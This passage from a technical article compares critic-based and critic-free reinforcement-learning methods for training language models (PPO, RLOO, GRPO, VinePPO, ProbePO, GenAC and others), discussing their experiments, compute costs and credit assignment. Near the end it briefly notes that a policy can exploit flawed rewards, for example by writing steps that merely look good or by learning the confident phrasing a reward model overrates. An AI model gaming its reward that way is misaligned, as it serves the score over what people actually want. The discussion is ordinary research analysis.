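The left side is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, applied to the whole response $y$. The right side is the token-level policy gradient with the same multiplier, $R-b$, for every token. Both adjust the probability of each token. PPO with a critic does too, but its multiplier can vary from one prefix to the next.

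### Baselines from other responses

A one-action method still needs a baseline, and the simplest is a running average of all rewards so far. This ignores differences between prompts. If responses to one prompt typically score 8 and responses to another typically score 3, training with a running average of 5 raises the probability of nearly all responses to the first prompt and lowers it for nearly all responses to the second, regardless of how each compares with other responses to the same prompt.

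REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF from earlier work, samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The average of the other responses' rewards is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's value, $V(s_0)$, and needs no extra network. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the tokens being evaluated, as the proof about baselines requires.

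Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss.

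Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, which is 1/3 for a correct solution and 2/3 for an incorrect one. Every token in the correct solutions therefore gets an advantage of +0.67, and every token in the incorrect ones gets −0.67. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, 0.5, which gives +0.5 and −0.5. It then divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1.

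The difference between 0.67 and 0.5 is unimportant. For any rewards, subtracting the average of the whole group gives $(k-1)/k$ times the RLOO advantage, which is three quarters of it here. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a higher learning rate can compensate for it.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the standard deviation varies between prompts. If one of 64 solutions is correct, its scaled advantage is +7.9, and each failure gets −0.13. Scaling gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With a reward model, it can also magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 5.01, 4.99, 4.99 and 5.01 produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as the two successes and two failures. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, warn that scaling can overweight uninformative groups, especially when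 rewards are continuous. In most of their simulated control experiments, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division.

Pass/fail rewards have a different drawback. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy. A policy that solves a problem 90 percent of the time will produce four correct solutions in about two thirds of groups of four. Scores from a reward model are seldom exactly equal, so this rarely happens in RLHF.

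### What a critic costs

*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic for two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. And because the reward model usually scores only the last token, it may be difficult to train a value function that is accurate at every token. The paper adds that comparing a group of responses to the same question suits a reward model, which is trained on such comparisons.

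These arguments rested on plausibility and on savings in computing resources. The experiments compared GRPO with methods that fine-tune on correct solutions, not with PPO and a critic. The rewards came from a reward model trained on automatic judgments of whether answers were correct, not on people's preferences.

GRPO saves substantial memory by removing the critic. By Lambert's count, it reduces the copies of the language model from three (the policy, its frozen reference and the critic) to two, not counting any reward model. In a common setup, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen network needs about 2. If each network has 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 112 gigabytes each, and the frozen reference and reward model take 14 each. Removing the critic cuts the total from 252 gigabytes to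 140, or by 44 percent, before counting the memory needed to process and generate text.

In exchange, the policy has to write several responses to each prompt. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as swapping a memory bottleneck for a computing one and gives 64 or more responses per prompt as typical for GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each additional response contributes its own term to the gradient as well as helping to form the baseline. A developer with enough compute for 512 responses per update can generate four for each of 128 prompts instead of one for each of 512, which reduces the variety of prompts without increasing the amount of generated text. RLHF may also need fewer responses per prompt than mathematics. Averaged over three settings, Ahmadian and colleagues' win rate for RLOO was 61.3 percent with two responses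 per prompt and 61.9 percent with four.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) makes a related complaint about critics. The paper introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. To explain why PPO can be unstable, it rewrites the RLHF objective so that the reward appears with a normalizing term subtracted:

$$\beta\log\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

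Here $\rho$ is the frozen starting model. The term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but omitting it can make the gradient very noisy. A learned value function can replace it, though the paper remarks that this "can also be difficult to optimize", without giving any measurement of the difficulty. Because the term depends only on the prompt, the function has to learn just one number per prompt, which is easier than valuing every prefix. The average of a group of responses provides a similar baseline.

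### The Cohere experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the one-action view with preference rewards on two public datasets: TL;DR (Reddit posts with summaries) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). They trained the open model Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH. In each setting, every method that used a reward model used the same one.

"Back to Basics" reports a preliminary experiment with Llama on the HH dataset, using PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and turning it off did no harm.

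The λ comparison is good evidence against bootstrapping with this critic. An accurate critic would have reduced noise at λ = 0 without adding bias, so the decline suggests that the critic's predictions were too poor to replace the observed return. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that λ = 1 worked best for PPO in mathematics. But PPO with λ = 1 still subtracts a different critic prediction at every prefix, so the comparison doesn't show whether prefix values are useful as baselines. The responses were also short. For the Llama models on HH, most methods' responses averaged between 39 and 62 tokens, and the noise that bootstrapping removes tends to grow with length.

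The main experiment is more directly relevant to prefixes. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses to test prompts with reference responses from the dataset. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won. Each row below shows a modified version of the method in the row above it.

| Method | Change | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
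| PPO | | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient | No bootstrapping or clipping; the critic is only a baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | A running average of rewards replaces the critic | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | The average of the other responses replaces the running average | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, and Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modeling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. But the step that stopped modeling them, from the token-level policy gradient to REINFORCE, added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, at most about a tenth of the gap in any setting. The rest came from dropping bootstrapping and clipping, and from sampling several responses to each prompt.

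With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points, assuming the two sets of judgments are independent. The results on TL;DR and on HH with Pythia are near-ties, and the 3.0-point difference with Llama could also be due to chance. This calculation ignores differences between training runs, which would add uncertainty. The reward model's scores favored the whole-response methods more consistently. Together, the results support the claim that this critic's baselines brought no benefit, which is enough to justify leaving the critic out of a similar system.

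The results are weaker evidence about accurate prefix values. Moving from the token-level policy gradient to REINFORCE replaces a learned baseline, which can depend on both the prompt and the prefix, with one running average for all prompts. A critic that had learned only each prompt's average reward should already have done better than the running average, but the trained critic showed no advantage. It seems more likely that the critic had failed to learn even these averages than that a baseline for each prompt is worth little and RLOO gained mainly from generating more responses. If the number of responses were the main cause, one would expect a clearer gain from doubling it a second time, but the average win rate rose from 54.6 percent with REINFORCE to 61.3 percent with two responses per prompt, then barely changed with four.

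The PPO baseline is also open to doubt. On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 judged HH responses on helpfulness, and a 16-token reply will seldom win on that criterion. A miscalibrated critic can cause this kind of collapse, so PPO's score may reflect a failed run more than the method's ability. The study's largest gap, 32.1 points, comes from this setting, and 20.3 of those points separate PPO from the token-level policy gradient.

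Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. All the methods ended up with the lowest rate tested, so the extra option didn't favor RLOO, but PPO might have done better with an even lower rate. Others also seem to have struggled with PPO on this dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that no prompt or sampling temperature the researchers tried made a publicly available PPO model trained on HH outperform an untuned Pythia-2.8B. If experienced researchers struggle to get PPO to work, that is a practical reason to use simpler methods. It is weaker evidence that a well-tuned critic would have lost to them.

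The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a smaller concern. Ahmadian and colleagues list it as a limitation because they did not compare its judgments with people's. In the human study in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with one another, or more often. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, but they could explain a gap of one or two points.

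### Deterministic transitions and the value of a prefix

Treating a whole response as one action, rather than each token, reduces the problem to a bandit problem without changing the best policy or the expected gradient. It can still change how much the policy learns from each response, as the five-step solution showed.

Deterministic transitions also don't make all prefixes equally promising. In chess, a move fully determines the next position, but some positions are far better than others because the result depends on later moves. In text, the later moves are tokens sampled from the policy. If anything, determinism makes prefix values more useful, because a token's advantage is then the difference between the values of the prefix with and without that token. With random transitions, one would also have to separate the quality of the action from chance in the transition.

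In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) measured how informative prefixes are in mathematics with checkable answers. They cut solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at various points and had the model finish each prefix 32 times. On problems from AIME 2024 and from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the success rate often settled well before the end of the solution. Late recoveries from earlier mistakes were not the dominant pattern. An estimate from 32 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.09, so the method would miss small changes, but it can show when the outcome is largely decided.

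Hwang and Kim's method draws a random cutoff for each response and updates the policy only on the tokens before it. To keep the expected update unchanged, the method divides each token's contribution by its chance of inclusion, so a token with a 50% chance of inclusion counts double when it is included. The distribution of cutoffs depends on how quickly the reward becomes predictable. Hwang and Kim report large savings in computation and memory on mathematics and RLHF tasks, with accuracy similar to that of other critic-free methods. A developer can thus use the information in prefixes without training a critic to value them.

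*DeepSeekMath* also contains evidence that training works better when tokens in the same response can receive different advantages. In one version of GRPO, a reward model scored every step of a solution, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that ended at or after it. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version outperformed the one that scored only the outcome. The result doesn't show that a critic trained on outcomes would have helped, because the step scores added information that the outcome alone doesn't provide.

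A finding from *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) suggests one reason why a baseline for each prefix helped so little in the Cohere experiments. The PPO critics in that study distinguished between responses but did not track how the value changed within one. Such a critic gives nearly the same baseline at every prefix of a response, so removing the critic would sacrifice little credit assignment, however informative the true values were.

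Researchers also disagree about why critic-free training works as well as it does. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that group baselines generally aren't enough to replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning, and that plain REINFORCE and PPO do unexpectedly well on language models. It argues that GRPO's baseline can't be the whole explanation. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' view that a pretrained policy is an unusually easy starting point.

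### Critic-free training in 2026

Critic-free methods have become the usual choice in open-source work. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek-R1, citing memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. Hwang and Kim describe RLHF as increasingly reliant on critic-free methods. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on these algorithms, that many RLHF implementations treat the entire response as a single action. Closed labs publish much less about their algorithms, so it is harder to know how often they use critics.

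DeepSeek has also used GRPO beyond mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to train a general-purpose model and again mentions the size of the critic. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models for different domains with GRPO, then taught a single model to imitate more than ten of them. For tasks whose results are hard to check, it replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which judged responses against written criteria. GRPO still did not need to estimate the value of unfinished text.

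There are exceptions, particularly when each response takes a lot of compute to generate. An agent may work through dozens of turns before it receives a reward, and a group method has to run it many times on the same task to get a baseline. *S3AC* (2026) cites two systems, SAO and CompactionRL, that train large models using PPO with one attempt per task, which leaves no group to compare. *SAPO* (2026) adds that group methods, unlike a value network, cannot apply what they learn about the value of one state to another. Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did best when batches were small, and they describe a renewed interest in critics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses the predictions of a frozen, pretrained critic as the reward itself.

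## The case for keeping the values and estimating them better

The Cohere experiments showed that one critic's predictions were not useful, but they could not show whether accurate predictions would be. Several groups of researchers believe accurate predictions would be useful, and they attribute the problem to the ordinary critic, which learns from one noisy outcome per response and must make each estimate in a single pass. They want to keep prefix values in training but estimate them another way.

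The main argument starts from the finding that a few steps decide the outcome of most mathematical solutions. If every step in a response gets the same advantage, it takes many responses to average out the noise from the other steps, and difficult problems with checkable answers are scarce. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy, which improves fastest with more experience. Kazemnejad and colleagues think that because a language model is already competent when this stage begins, it makes more sense to spend computing time on getting each update right.

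Shan and colleagues compare values with rewards for good intermediate steps, another way to judge unfinished work. A policy can exploit such rewards by writing steps that merely look good. An inaccurate value baseline makes training noisier but doesn't give the policy a new target to optimize.

All the training runs in this section used checkable rewards, and most of them were in mathematics.

### Sampling continuations at every step

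VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, replaces the critic with continuation sampling. It splits each response into reasoning steps and, at every boundary between steps, estimates the value as the average reward of $K$ continuations. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimate after it. The policy does not train on the continuations, and the rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO.

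This is the λ = 0 formula with averages in place of a critic's predictions. A critic may overrate the same kind of prefix every time, but an average of fresh continuations is too high or too low only by chance, so its errors cancel over many responses. The expected gradient is therefore correct for any $K$, even $K=1$.

In the five-step solution, the chance of success was 0.4 until the policy expanded the product, and 1.0 afterwards. With nine continuations per prefix, the estimate after the first step would be 0.4 with a standard error of 0.16. After the second step it would be exactly 1, because every continuation succeeds. The expansion would get a credit of about +0.6 with a standard error of 0.16, and the last three steps would get exactly 0. The announcement would get 0 with a standard error of 0.23. The errors in neighboring steps' credits are also linked. If the estimate between the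 first two steps is 0.1 too high, the announcement gets 0.1 too much and the expansion 0.1 too little. The method needs 45 extra continuations, nine from the prompt and nine from each of the four unfinished solutions.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on MATH and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath. Every method trained on 64 responses to each problem. The figures are percentages of test problems solved at the first attempt:

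| Test and model | Before RL | GRPO | RLOO | PPO | VinePPO, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.1B | 40.3 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 69.6 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| MATH, 1.1B | 15.5 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| MATH, 7B | 32.8 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO did best in all four settings. For the same accuracy on the training problems, it also solved more test problems than the other methods, which matters if hard problems are scarce.

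PPO's critic was poor at telling good next steps from bad ones, but PPO still beat GRPO and RLOO in every setting. With the larger model, it led them by about six points on MATH, nearly twice VinePPO's lead over PPO. So a flawed critic was better than none here, the opposite of what Ahmadian and colleagues found with preference rewards. Tuning may explain part of PPO's lead, because the researchers searched extensively for good PPO settings, while GRPO and RLOO started from those settings and got some further tuning to keep them stable. Tuning is unlikely to explain VinePPO's lead over PPO, because VinePPO used PPO's settings unchanged.

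VinePPO's gain over PPO could come from more accurate values, from narrower credit or from both. PPO worked best with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, while VinePPO credits each step with just the change in value it caused. Such narrow credit is safe only if the values are accurate, so in practice the two go together.

VinePPO scored higher with more continuations per estimate ($K$), but even one was enough to beat PPO. On MATH with the 1.1B model, it scored 19.9 with $K=1$, 21.2 with $K=3$ and 23.0 with $K=9$, compared with PPO's 18.1. With $K=1$, each estimate is either 0 or 1, so the advantage of a step can only be −1, 0 or +1. These crude estimates still worked better than the critic's, apparently because their errors were random.

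The sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower for the 1.1B model and up to twice as slow for the 7B model. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in fewer iterations and less total time. The smaller model took a ninth of the iterations and a third of the time, and the larger one took 36 percent of the iterations and 66 percent of the time. Raising $K$ also reduced the total time to reach a given accuracy.

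These savings may not carry over to long responses. If responses become twice as long, there are twice as many prefixes to sample from and each continuation is about twice as long, so sampling takes about four times as much computation. Shan and colleagues estimated the computation needed for responses averaging 2,048 tokens, with four continuations sampled about every 120 tokens. The policy would have to generate about 34 tokens of continuations for every token of the responses it trains on, and an iteration would take 4.3 times as much computation as PPO's. With nine continuations, the same formula gives about nine times as much as PPO's.

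### Choosing which prefixes to sample

If most steps barely change the chance of success, most of those continuations measure differences close to zero. Sampling only where the outcome is likely to change can save a lot of computation, provided that finding those places takes little computation.

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) samples continuations from places where the policy is uncertain. It starts with a GRPO group and finds the step boundaries in each response. It scores each boundary by the highest entropy over the next eight tokens, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The policy has already computed these probabilities, so scoring takes almost no extra compute. The method then ranks the boundaries from the whole group together and samples continuations only at the top few. One set of experiments used a budget of 40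 continuations per group, with eight from each of five prefixes.

Eight continuations give a noisy average, so the method pulls it toward the average reward of the group, $\bar R$:

$$\hat V = \frac{M\,\hat V_{\text{raw}} + n_0\,\bar R}{M+n_0}$$

Here $M$ is the number of continuations, and $n_0$ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the group average. With $n_0=4$ and a group in which half the responses succeeded, seven successes in eight continuations give an estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.875. Pulling the estimates toward the group average makes them less noisy but biases them toward it. The differences between successive estimates then shift credit between parts of the response, while the average advantage of the response's tokens stays at the GRPO value.

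Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-7B on MATH problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Their method, ProbePO, scored 19.34 percent, GRPO 17.62 and VinePPO 17.31. ProbePO took 76 percent less training time than VinePPO, which used 10.7 times as many continuations per update. VinePPO's failure to beat GRPO is a reason for caution about the earlier results, which showed it clearly ahead with a version of the same model. It doesn't refute them, because Hu and colleagues ran VinePPO as a competitor to their own method and averaged over several benchmarks beyond MATH, but VinePPO's advantage evidently depends on the details of the set-up.

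ProbePO also beat GRPO with the same training time, averaging 1.95 points higher after about 11 hours on a 4-billion-parameter model. Sampling at random positions instead of uncertain ones lowered the score by 1.3 points, and leaving out the pull toward the group average lowered it by 1.2. Entropy is still a rough guide, since its rank correlation with a direct estimate of how much the choice of next token affected the reward was only about 0.27.

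Another option is to use a language model to choose where to estimate values. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act over many turns, with a method called ProVer. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reads one successful attempt at a task, searches through the failed ones, and proposes a segment of at most four turns that may have determined the outcome. ProVer restores the environment to its state just before the segment and has the policy complete the attempt eight times, then does another eight runs from the state just after the segment. If the success rate is higher from the later state, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise, it leaves the advantage unchanged.

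So the judge decides where to measure, and the continuations decide how much credit to give. This division seems to work. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, average scores over a simulated household, a simulated shop and a search task were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch, which turns a judge's verdicts directly into credit | 62.3 |
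| ProVer with random segments | 59.7 |
| ProVer | 64.4 |

The second row rules out the explanation that ProVer did better because it generated more text. Random segments gave no benefit either. On the search task, the success rate rose across only 19.5 percent of them, compared with 62.5 percent of the segments the judge proposed. Replacing the mini version of GPT-5.4 with the stronger full version as the judge lowered scores on all three tasks. Jung and colleagues report variation only over repeated evaluations, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with a second training run.

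Discarding the negative differences biases the credit upward. With eight continuations on each side of a segment and a 50% chance of success, the difference has a standard error of 0.25, so a segment that had no effect would still get an average bonus of about 0.1. That is small compared with the +0.75 that GRPO gives a success when two of eight attempts succeed.

ProVer added little overhead. It generated 2 to 17 percent more text than GRPO, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, or about $4 to $11 for a run of 100 steps. But it needs an environment that can be rewound, such as a simulated shop. A live website or a conversation with a real customer usually can't be.

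### Pooling similar prefixes

Fresh continuations would be unnecessary if the responses already in the batch contained enough information to estimate a prefix's value. Long prefixes are repeated exactly too rarely for this, but two solutions may reach the same point in different words. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to recognize such prefixes and average the rewards that followed them.

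Numca describes a prefix by the set of integers, decimals and fractions that have appeared so far, and estimates its value as the average final reward of all responses that passed through the same set. If six responses to a geometry problem have found a radius of 12 and four of them end correctly, the estimate at that point is 0.67, regardless of how each response worded its reasoning. Computing this takes only simple bookkeeping. However, the set of numbers is a crude summary, because Numca would also include a response that had mistaken 12 for the diameter. And if no other response shares the same numbers, the average is just the response's own reward. Subtracting that average from the reward leaves an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from those tokens.

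Hista applies the same idea to text without numbers. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers called hidden states, and similar passages tend to have similar hidden states. Hista compares each prefix with prefixes from the other responses to the same prompt, finds the nearest ones, and averages their final rewards with weights inversely proportional to distance. If the three nearest prefixes lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 and led to rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the estimate is

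$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.25\cdot 0}{1+0.5+0.25} \approx 0.86$$

With 40 responses per problem, Hista was about as accurate as an average of two fresh continuations. It needs no critic or extra text, and Chen and colleagues report that it is about as efficient as GRPO. Numca was slightly more accurate on problems with many numbers but no better than the group average on science questions, where numbers are rare.

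The gains in training were small. Adding Numca to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 54.1 to 55.5 percent. Chen and colleagues added Hista to three GRPO-style methods, using models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the average score rose in 19 of 21 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The two exceptions were a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO, a method that optimizes whole responses, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 series. Differences of this size can arise by chance between two runs of the same method, so no single comparison is strong evidence of a gain, but 19 rises out of 21 would be hard to explain by chance alone.

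A single wrong sign is also a problem for Hista, which can distinguish a correct expansion from an incorrect one only if the model's hidden states already reflect the error.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues keep a trained critic but have it reason in writing before it predicts a value. Their generative critic, part of a system called GenAC, is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the predicted chance of success. They prompt the critic to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from its work so far, and look for progress and errors before estimating the policy's chance of success.

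The prompt also includes the policy's size and a running average of its recent rewards, the same hints that Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5. A typical prompt describes an 8-billion-parameter model that succeeds 29 percent of the time. The average changes as the policy improves, which helps the critic adjust its predictions. GPT-5's predictions were still poor with these hints, so the critic also trains on the policy's own results.

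The critic's training has three stages:

1. GPT-5 writes sample assessments of partial solutions, and the critic learns to imitate them. This mainly teaches it a stable format and length of reasoning. Skipping this stage made its final predictions only slightly worse.
2. With the policy frozen, the critic trains by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of the policy's responses. Its reward for predicting $\hat v$ when the outcome is $r$ is $1-(r-\hat v)^2$.
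3. The policy and the critic train together. The policy uses PPO with λ = 1, so the critic's predictions serve only as baselines.

In the second stage, predicting the true value earns the highest average reward, just as it minimizes an ordinary critic's average squared-error loss. If the policy succeeds 30 percent of the time from some prefix, a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, a prediction of 0 earns 0.70 and a prediction of 1 earns 0.30.

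In the main experiment, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. GenAC reached 51.9 percent, compared with 49.5 to 50.2 percent for three runs of GRPO and 50.4 to 51.2 percent for three runs with an ordinary, pretrained critic. GenAC's lead grew in the second half of training, which suggests that longer runs would widen it.

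However, GenAC had only one run, which beat the best run with an ordinary critic by just 0.7 points. Most of its gain over the ordinary critic's run in the main experiment came from two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It gained about four points on each of these and less than 0.7 on each of the other four benchmarks. The result is encouraging, but a second run could change the lead considerably.

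The critic's reasoning took a lot of computation because the critic wrote an assessment about every 120 tokens. Shan and colleagues estimate that an iteration took 2.1 times as much computation as PPO's and 3.8 times as much as GRPO's, though half as much as VinePPO's. Using five assessments of a long response instead of 33 would reduce the computation to about 1.2 times PPO's, but they did not train with so few. They also compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, although GRPO could have trained for more steps with the same computation.

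### A critic with extra information

A critic can also use information that the policy doesn't have. Developers often have a reference answer during training, and showing it to the critic can make a hard prediction easier, because the critic can compare the unfinished text with the answer. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. Robotics researchers had already used the idea, for instance by showing the critic the full state of a simulation while the policy saw only camera images.

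The policy itself never sees the extra information, but one might still worry that the information distorts training. It doesn't if it meets one condition. Let $z$ be the extra information. Given the prefix $s$, $z$ must be statistically independent of the next token $a$. Then the average over both splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\mid s\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[b(s,z)\mid s\right]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\mid s\right] = 0$$

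The second factor is zero by the same argument as for ordinary baselines. A reference answer meets the condition because it existed before the response. The other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy sampled those responses independently. The response's own later tokens and reward do not meet it. A critic given that reward could predict every outcome perfectly, which would make all the advantages zero. The guarantee also assumes λ = 1, because with a lower λ an imperfect critic's later predictions enter the advantage.

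Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. In Sudoku, the critic saw the solved grid, so it only had to compare two grids instead of solving much of the puzzle. In CodeIO, the policy predicts a program's output or finds an input that would produce a given output. For this task, the critic saw the other three responses in the group and their rewards, but was not given the answer.

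The privileged critic produced a better policy than the ordinary critic or the group average on both tasks. Its advantage over the ordinary critic was larger in Sudoku. In CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while the privileged critic overtook both, and its lead was still growing at the end. The curves average three runs per method. The critic affected the policy only by reducing noise, so these gains are good evidence that a better baseline is worthwhile. The Sudoku result in particular suggests that the ordinary critic was failing because its task was too hard, and that the values themselves were useful.

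Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a cheaper safeguard, TETHER, for cases where an ordinary critic may be unreliable. It mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$b(s_t) = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,\hat V(s_t)$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, so training begins with the group average alone. After each batch, the method finds the weight that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, blends it with earlier estimates, and uses the result for the next batch. It waits until the next batch because a weight fitted to a batch's own rewards would break the independence condition.

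TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its test. It also beat the group average on formal mathematics and a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and matched it on CodeIO. In Sudoku it came closer to the group average than the ordinary critic did, but still fell short. This is odd because the weight on the critic rose higher in Sudoku than in any other task, which means that the critic's predictions were improving on the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on a poor critic early in training does lasting damage, which would explain why the ordinary critic did so badly in Sudoku. The delayed weight may not have prevented this damage entirely. Prediction error may also be the wrong thing to minimize, because an error matters more at tokens that have a large effect on the policy's parameters, and the fitted weight ignores this.

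Each critic used two additional eight-GPU machines, one to train it and one to run it. That raised the total from three machines to five for CodeIO and from four to six for Sudoku. The comparison held the number of responses constant but not the amount of computation, so the group average might have done better with the extra machines. This objection does not apply to the privileged critic's lead over the ordinary one, because both ran on the same machines.

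### Using these estimators with a reward model

None of these experiments used rewards learned from people's preferences. Continuation sampling would need the least change to use them, since a reward model can score a finished continuation as easily as a finished response. Each continuation would require one additional pass through the reward model. If the reward includes a KL penalty at each token, the continuations' returns have to include it too. Many chat responses are short compared with mathematical reasoning, which would limit the compute needed.

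More accurate credit assignment would help the policy raise its score, whether or not the score reflects what people want. If a reward model overrates confident language, continuation sampling would give credit to the confident sentence, and training would reinforce it. But VinePPO solved more problems than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If this carried over to RLHF, the policy could gain as much reward as with PPO while staying closer to the text on which the reward model is reliable.

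ProbePO's search for uncertain places doesn't depend on the reward, so it would work unchanged with a reward model. ProVer relies on a clear division between success and failure, so one would have to choose a cutoff score or contrast the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest.

Numca is of little use where answers contain few numbers. Hista only averages rewards, so it could be used with a reward model's scores. It improved results on general questions and programming as well as mathematics, but all of these tasks had checkable answers. No one has tested whether people find responses with similar hidden states similarly appealing.

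The generative critic would need a new scale, because a reward model's score is not a probability of success. It would also have to learn how the reward model scores answers, including its errors. Reasoning about whether an answer is good may not reveal these patterns, and only training on the actual scores would.

Most open-ended requests have no reference answer to show a privileged critic. The version from CodeIO would still work, because it needs only the other responses to the same prompt and their scores, which RLOO and GRPO already collect. TETHER needs only the scores and an ordinary critic. Venkatraman and colleagues also suggest showing the critic the grading criteria. This would suit systems where a language model scores responses against a written list of criteria that the policy does not see.

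## The case for having people label partial text, and how well they can

All the estimators described so far calculate the value of unfinished text from the scores of finished texts. A developer could estimate it more directly by asking raters how good an unfinished response is and training the critic on their answers.

Standard RLHF doesn't have people label partial text. Raters see only complete responses and the critic learns from the returns, so a rater's difficulty in judging half a paragraph can't put a wrong label into the critic's training data. It still affects the critic indirectly, because if people can't judge partial text reliably, developers have little reason to collect such judgments. Without them, the critic has only one outcome per response to learn from. Reward models also aren't trained on prefixes, which matters when a developer uses one to score unfinished text or initialize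 a critic.

People often disagree about complete text too. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students compared pairs of complete responses. They agreed 70 percent of the time about helpfulness and 86 percent about harmlessness. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

### Three readings of "better so far"

Suppose that a user asks whether to repay a loan early or invest the money, and a rater sees the openings of two answers. Opening A is a clear and accurate overview of what to consider. Opening B starts a calculation with the user's own figures, correct up to this point but clumsily written. The policy always finishes A as a decent general answer, which the reward model scores at 4. If the policy gets the rest of the arithmetic in B right, the answer scores 6, and if not, it scores −6. (The three scores come from a proof by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective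 Reward Guided Text Generation*.) The better opening depends on what the question means:

| Meaning of "better so far" | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text to date | Polished | Clumsy | A |
| Expected score, if the policy gets the arithmetic right 50% of the time | 4 | 0 | A |
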